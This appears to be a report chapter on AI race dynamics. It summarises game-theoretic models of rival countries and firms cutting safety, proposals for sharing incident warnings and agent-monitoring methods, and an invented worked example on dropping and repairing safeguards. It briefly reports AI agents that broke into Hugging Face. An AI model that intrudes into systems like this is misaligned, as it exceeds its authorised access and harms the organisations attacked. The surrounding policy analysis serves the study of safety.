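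Permissive action links, which are locks on nuclear weapons, were easy to share because Soviet engineers could design their own from the basic idea, without seeing the inside of an American warhead. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about them.

Later attempts to share nuclear safety technology were harder. Chinese weapons scientists asked for American help with nuclear weapon locks in the 1990s, and the United States refused. After 2001, it spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, mostly on equipment and training. It did not share its own locks, which Pakistani officials would probably have suspected of containing a hidden off switch.

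Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues found that rival countries' best prospects for cooperating on AI safety are in ways to check that others are keeping an agreement and in shared procedures for safety work (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025).

| What a country could share | How it would benefit | What the rival might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about AI incidents | Fewer mistaken accusations | Clues about weak points |
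| Ways of testing models | The rival finds dangerous faults earlier | Knowledge of what the tests miss |
| Methods of monitoring and stopping agents | The rival is less likely to lose control | More dependable military AI |
| Methods of guarding weights | Criminals steal fewer models | Better protection against foreign spies |

General safety methods are the easiest to share. A country could explain how it tests whether a model helps with biological weapons without revealing the test questions, which might themselves be dangerous. Advice on protecting model weights is harder to share, because measures that keep criminals out of Chinese laboratories would also hinder American intelligence. The US government might still accept that drawback for models that could help terrorists.

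Talks can be useful even if the two countries share little technology. Former American officials told Chow that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China presumably learns something about the United States too, but better information on both sides makes another missile gap less likely.

The incident channel may be the most valuable part. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese power company instead, Beijing could easily have mistaken it for an attack by the American government. A quick call might prevent retaliation, although US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has pointed out that most governments have no AI department to call. The caller would also need to know what had happened, and OpenAI took days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

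## Adding up gains and risks over short and long horizons

A country that rushes AI development may benefit within weeks but suffer a disaster years later, so whether it comes out ahead can depend on the time horizon. It also depends on how much caution its rivals give up in response. Researchers have studied that response with simplified mathematical models of races. These models help show which assumptions lead to racing or restraint, but they can't predict what the US or China will do.

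### Why two teams might both cut safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

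Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose *n* teams have chosen the same safety level and nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

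- Its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/*µ*.
- The team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be riskier by ε, so it loses ε/*n*.

Teams cut safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, they choose complete safety. This is an equilibrium because no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

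When *µ* = 0.5, skipping precautions can matter more than skill. With two teams at enmity 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75%. At enmity 0.5, each chooses a level of 0.5, and the risk falls to 50%. With five teams at enmity 1, the risk would be 90%.

Both teams would prefer a safe race. The formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each team an expected payoff of 0.125 at enmity 1, compared with 0.5 if both were completely safe. They cut safety anyway, because if only one team stayed safe, it would probably lose.

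Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks for two teams with *µ* = 0.5:

| What the teams know | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 75% | 50% |
| Only their own | 83% | 78% |
| Both teams' | 83% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader can set its safety level to its capability lead divided by enmity, because the second team would then have to take too much risk to overtake it. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2 at enmity 1, or 0.4 at enmity 0.5.

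This fits Aschenbrenner's view that a longer lead leaves more room for caution. But in this model the lead comes from skill, and a team chooses its safety level only once, so it can't cut safety to gain a lead and then use that lead to become safer. The result therefore supports good research and secure weights more than it supports skipping tests.

*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) applies similar reasoning to states. A state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. One that learns it is far behind may give up, which makes the race safer. In this model, public information about capabilities is usually safer than private information, unless a small lead can decide the race.

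### When cutting safety pays

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that an unsafe winner harms everyone. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) starts with risks that fall only on the unsafe player. Safe players advance at speed 1 and unsafe players at a faster speed, *v*, but an unsafe player has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has won.

In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything players earn along the way. Two unsafe players share the same prize as two safe ones, but they get it *v* times as fast. Han et al. count winnings per round, so both players do better if they both cut safety when (1 − *p*)*v* is more than 1, which means *p* is below 1 − 1/*v*.

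Players are tempted to cut safety even when this hurts the group, because an unsafe player facing a safe one takes the whole prize. If players tend to copy whoever is doing best, unsafe play spreads whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*v*). When unsafe players are 50% faster, cutting safety is good for the group if *p* is below 33%, but unsafe play spreads whenever *p* is below 78%. Between these limits, players cut safety even though everyone would be better off playing safe. Safety rules help in this range, which widens with more players.

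In a long race, speed matters less and the chance of getting caught matters more. Players may then be too cautious, so Han and colleagues suggest encouraging some risk-taking when setbacks are unlikely.

A 33% risk of disaster is acceptable in this model because a player who has a setback loses only its winnings. The same risk sounds reckless for a country, which could also lose much of what it already had. If a player also lost ten times what a safe player would win in each setback, then with the same speed advantage, cutting safety would be good for the group only if the risk were below about 4%.

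### Three racing companies

Gan's model of AI companies, discussed earlier, includes time more explicitly. It starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It represents the danger in between as a hazard, which is the chance of a catastrophe each month given that none has happened yet.

Hazards add up. If the total is *H*, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives *H* = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

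Part of the hazard comes from having a powerful model in use, and grows every month. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet, and grows with each increase in capability. Safety research reduces both parts. A year of research at the usual rate cuts the later hazard at any capability level to about 36% of what it would have been.

Three racing companies finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one rule limited the computing power they all use to make models more capable, and the limit were set at the best level for the companies as a group, they would finish in 69 months with a 5.8% risk. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the risk would be 47%.

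The companies race mainly to win the market. Each would accept another month of delay only if it reduced the total hazard by at least 0.083, of which 0.075 comes from competition for the market. Under the common rule, the threshold is 0.0025. The accord doesn't weaken this motive, because a company that passes the audits still gains as much from being first.

If audits persuaded every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety work from 5% to 25%, the companies would also put more into capability research, leaving less for customers, and the risk would fall only to 53.6%. If they also followed the common rule, the risk would fall to 4.1%. If only one of the three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule, the risk would fall to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what it would be if all three slowed down.

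These figures are illustrations. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and didn't estimate them from evidence. If the risk started at 25% instead, the common rule would reduce it to 3.8%. Also, the players are companies in one country, with no foreign rival.

Delay helps only if safety research works. If the research taught companies nothing, going slower would only mean living with dangerous models for longer, and the companies Gan describes would have no reason to slow down even if they could do it together. Someone who expects little from safety research therefore has a coherent reason to hurry, while Amodei has a good reason to go slower because he expects much more from it.

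The risk in Gan's model also comes late, with three-quarters of the total hazard falling in roughly the last three of the 18 months. The chance of a catastrophe is about 29% by month 15 and 75% by month 18. A government that reviewed the race after a year would probably conclude that it was going well.

### A leading country and its follower

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the model to two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need about 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. The leader could therefore pause for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

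The table gives the risk of a global catastrophe while the follower keeps racing. In the first column of figures, the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country finishes, perhaps because it uses its own AI to defend against the other country's AI. In the second, both countries continue until they finish.

| What the leader does | Danger ends when one finishes | Both continue |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
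| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months without safety research | 71% | 96% |
| Spends 25% of its computing power on safety | 57% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

Spending more on safety here reduces the country's revenue but doesn't shorten its lead, because the extra computing power would otherwise have served customers. A pause also does much more good if researchers use the time to work on safety.

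The last two rows are a problem for supporters of regulation. Both rules make the leader's own programme safer if there is no follower. But they slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, which lets the follower's unsafe programme get close to the frontier. The rule about older models resembles Amodei's waiting period. Gan's result doesn't show that Amodei's rule would backfire, since the length and exceptions may differ, but the result is a good reason to put more of the delay early on.

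Most of the benefits disappear if the follower's programme stays dangerous after the leader finishes. The leader could reduce the risk by sharing what it learned about safety. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a 12-month pause would be 47% instead of 94%.

If both countries paused for 12 months, the risk would be 27%, only slightly lower than the 29% if the leader paused alone. An agreement would also let them pause for longer without the follower overtaking the leader. A joint pause of 24 months would reduce the risk to 7% if the first country to finish ended the danger, but only to 79% if it didn't.

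However, a pause becomes harder to police the longer it lasts. Both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that secretly restarted could catch up faster. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. With invented values for what each government wants and what inspections cost, both sides would accept the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to almost 32 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and both sides would accept the agreement only if monitoring were much cheaper.

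### Who slows down first

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when rivals would slow down without a government forcing them. In the model, two firms develop AI while safety improves at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh think the model may also apply to the United States and China.

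Let *q* be the speed at which safety improves, as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. There are two thresholds for the danger of racing, measured as a steady rate of disaster:

- Below (1 − *q*)(α − β), the firms won't keep to a safe pace.
- Between that and (1 − *q*)α, they may either race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
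- Above (1 − *q*)α, racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping to a safe pace still is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier because a firm that advances only as fast as safety does gives up less growth.

The leader has to concede first. It may hold back while the follower races to catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety does. The follower adds no danger while it is behind, because the risk depends on the most advanced AI. Most governments would find it hard to let a rival catch up, and a leader already far ahead of safety might prefer to keep racing.

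In a second model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms that stop can't restart. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may keep going until a disaster happens. Both always do so if each has too little trust that the other is rational.

Information helps more here than in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, where teams make one choice and can't respond to each other. Knowing who is ahead may encourage a rival to gamble, but a side may be able to slow down safely if it knows the other has done so.

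Followers may also behave differently from what the equations predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a two-player race game. Each round, players could move one step by choosing the safe option or one and a half by choosing the unsafe one. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. Players chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it.

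That evidence is tentative, because it came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had found no effect. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. Governments also have more time and advice than people playing a game.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a more reassuring conclusion about states. A state that is behind its rival won't use a risky technology unless it catches up, as long as it is weak or the two are only moderately hostile. The paper contrasts this with highly hostile rivals, so the conclusion offers little reassurance about them.

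### An invented example

Most of these models are about who wins a race, while a government also has to live with what it has built. A small example with invented figures makes the effect of time easier to see. Suppose a country drops some safeguards to get a lead, and let:

- *g* be how much the lead reduces the yearly risk of disaster from rivals: 1 percentage point;
- *L* be how long the lead lasts: half a year;
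- *d* be the yearly risk that the missing safeguards add: 0.8 percentage points;
- *R* be how long the country takes to repair them: for now, it never does.

The net gain in safety after *T* years is

*g* × min(*T*, *L*) − *d* × min(*T*, *R*),

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Adding up risks like this works only when they are small. Ten years at 0.8% a year really comes to about 7.7%, a little less than 8%.

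After three months the country has gained 0.25 points and lost 0.2, so it is 0.05 points safer. This net gain peaks at 0.1 points after six months, when the lead ends. The extra danger continues, and by seven and a half months the net gain is gone. After ten years the country is 7.5 points less safe.

| Case | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead, no repair | +0.05 | −0.3 | −1.9 | −7.5 |
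| Six-month lead, repair at six months | +0.05 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Ten-year lead, no repair | +0.05 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +2 |
| Six-month lead, no repair, and a one-off risk of 1 point | −0.95 | −1.3 | −2.9 | −8.5 |

The first three rows are identical after three months. A government that judged its decision at that point couldn't tell whether it had made a small permanent gain or a serious long-term mistake. It might be out of office before the difference became clear.

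The six-month lead in the example is generous because it is about as long as America's whole measured lead over China, much of which would exist even with full safeguards. *L* should include only the extra time the country gains by dropping safeguards. If that were two months, the advantage would disappear after two and a half.

### Repairing the safeguards, or hurrying again

In the long run, the country has a net gain only if *gL* is greater than *dR*. With a six-month lead, it has to repair the safeguards within seven and a half months. It is more likely to meet that deadline if it plans the repair before it speeds up development, and if it at first drops only safeguards it can restore quickly.

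Nobody has good measurements of *d* or *R* for frontier AI. OpenAI's first repair in July 2026 failed within a day, though its later work went much better. If someone steals a model's weights, the country can't restore the missing protection, and the extra danger lasts as long as the model remains useful to the thief.

Supporters of speed might answer that a country can keep hurrying and renew its lead with every new model. If each model replaced the last and the added risk stayed at 0.8 points a year, the country would gain 2 points, as it does with the ten-year lead in the table.

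But skipped safety work could also pile up. Suppose the country released a new model every six months, and each one added 0.8 points of yearly risk because nobody had repaired the earlier faults. After three years, the country would have gained 3 points from its continuous lead and lost 8.4 to the accumulated faults.

Added risk may also grow as AI becomes more capable. If *d* started at 0.8 points a year and doubled every year, even one round of missing safeguards would add about 8 points of risk over three years, instead of 2.4. Gan's models follow this pattern, with the greatest danger near the end.

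The formula understates the case for speed by assuming that the benefit ends when the lead does. Suppose a fifth of the benefit continued after the first six months, through stolen secrets or patched software. With repair at six months, the country would be 2 points better off after ten years, instead of 0.1. Without repair, it would still be 5.6 points worse off.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Some risks come all at once, as with the first atomic test. The first use of a much more capable AI might be similar, since its developers would know least about it then. If dropping safeguards added a one-off risk of 1 percentage point at first use, the three-month result in the example would fall from +0.05 to −0.95. Repairing the safeguards six months later wouldn't undo this, because the country would already have taken the risk.

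A one-off risk can make hurrying look worse in the short term than in the long term. With the ten-year lead, the country would take five years to offset the initial 1-point risk and would be 1 point better off after ten. The usual warning that hurrying helps now and hurts later is therefore not always right.

The country would probably survive a 1% risk of disaster, and its leaders might then conclude that the missing safeguards hadn't mattered. They would have learned very little, since 99 out of 100 such gambles turn out well. If they took the same gamble with 20 successive models, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%.

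So far the example has treated all disasters as equally bad. A government that considers loss of control worse than defeat can multiply *d* by how many times as bad as defeat it thinks the harm from missing safeguards would be. In the case with repair at six months, the small advantage disappears if that harm is only 25% worse than defeat on average. If it were ten times as bad, the country would be the equivalent of 3.5 points worse off. A government that thinks defeat would be permanent and most AI accidents would not can instead multiply *d* by a number below one.

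### If the rival also drops its safeguards

A rival that sees the country hurrying may hurry too. Suppose this cuts the lead from six months to three, and the rival's careless programme adds 0.3 points a year to the home country's risk through accidents or stolen models that spread across borders. After three months, the country is then 0.025 points worse off instead of slightly better off. Without repair, it is 0.85 points worse off after a year and 10.75 points worse off after ten.

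If the rival would have dropped its safeguards anyway, the home country can't avoid the extra 0.3 points by being careful, so they don't count against hurrying. The lead may also be worth more, because a careless rival could otherwise get ahead. If *g* rose to 1.5 points a year and the lead lasted six months, the advantage would last about 11 months without repair. Repairing the safeguards at six months would leave a permanent gain of 0.35 points. Supporters of speed usually have this situation in mind, and their case is stronger here, though the country still needs to repair its safeguards.

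Much depends on whether the rival is reacting to the country or would be reckless anyway, as in Glaser's test for arms races. A government also has less control over whether its rival restores safeguards than over whether it restores its own. If the rival is reacting, the home country could restore its own safeguards after six months and still be 3.15 points worse off after ten years, mostly because of the danger from abroad. If sharing safety methods halved that danger from the start, it would save 1.5 points over the ten years, three times the value of the original six-month lead.
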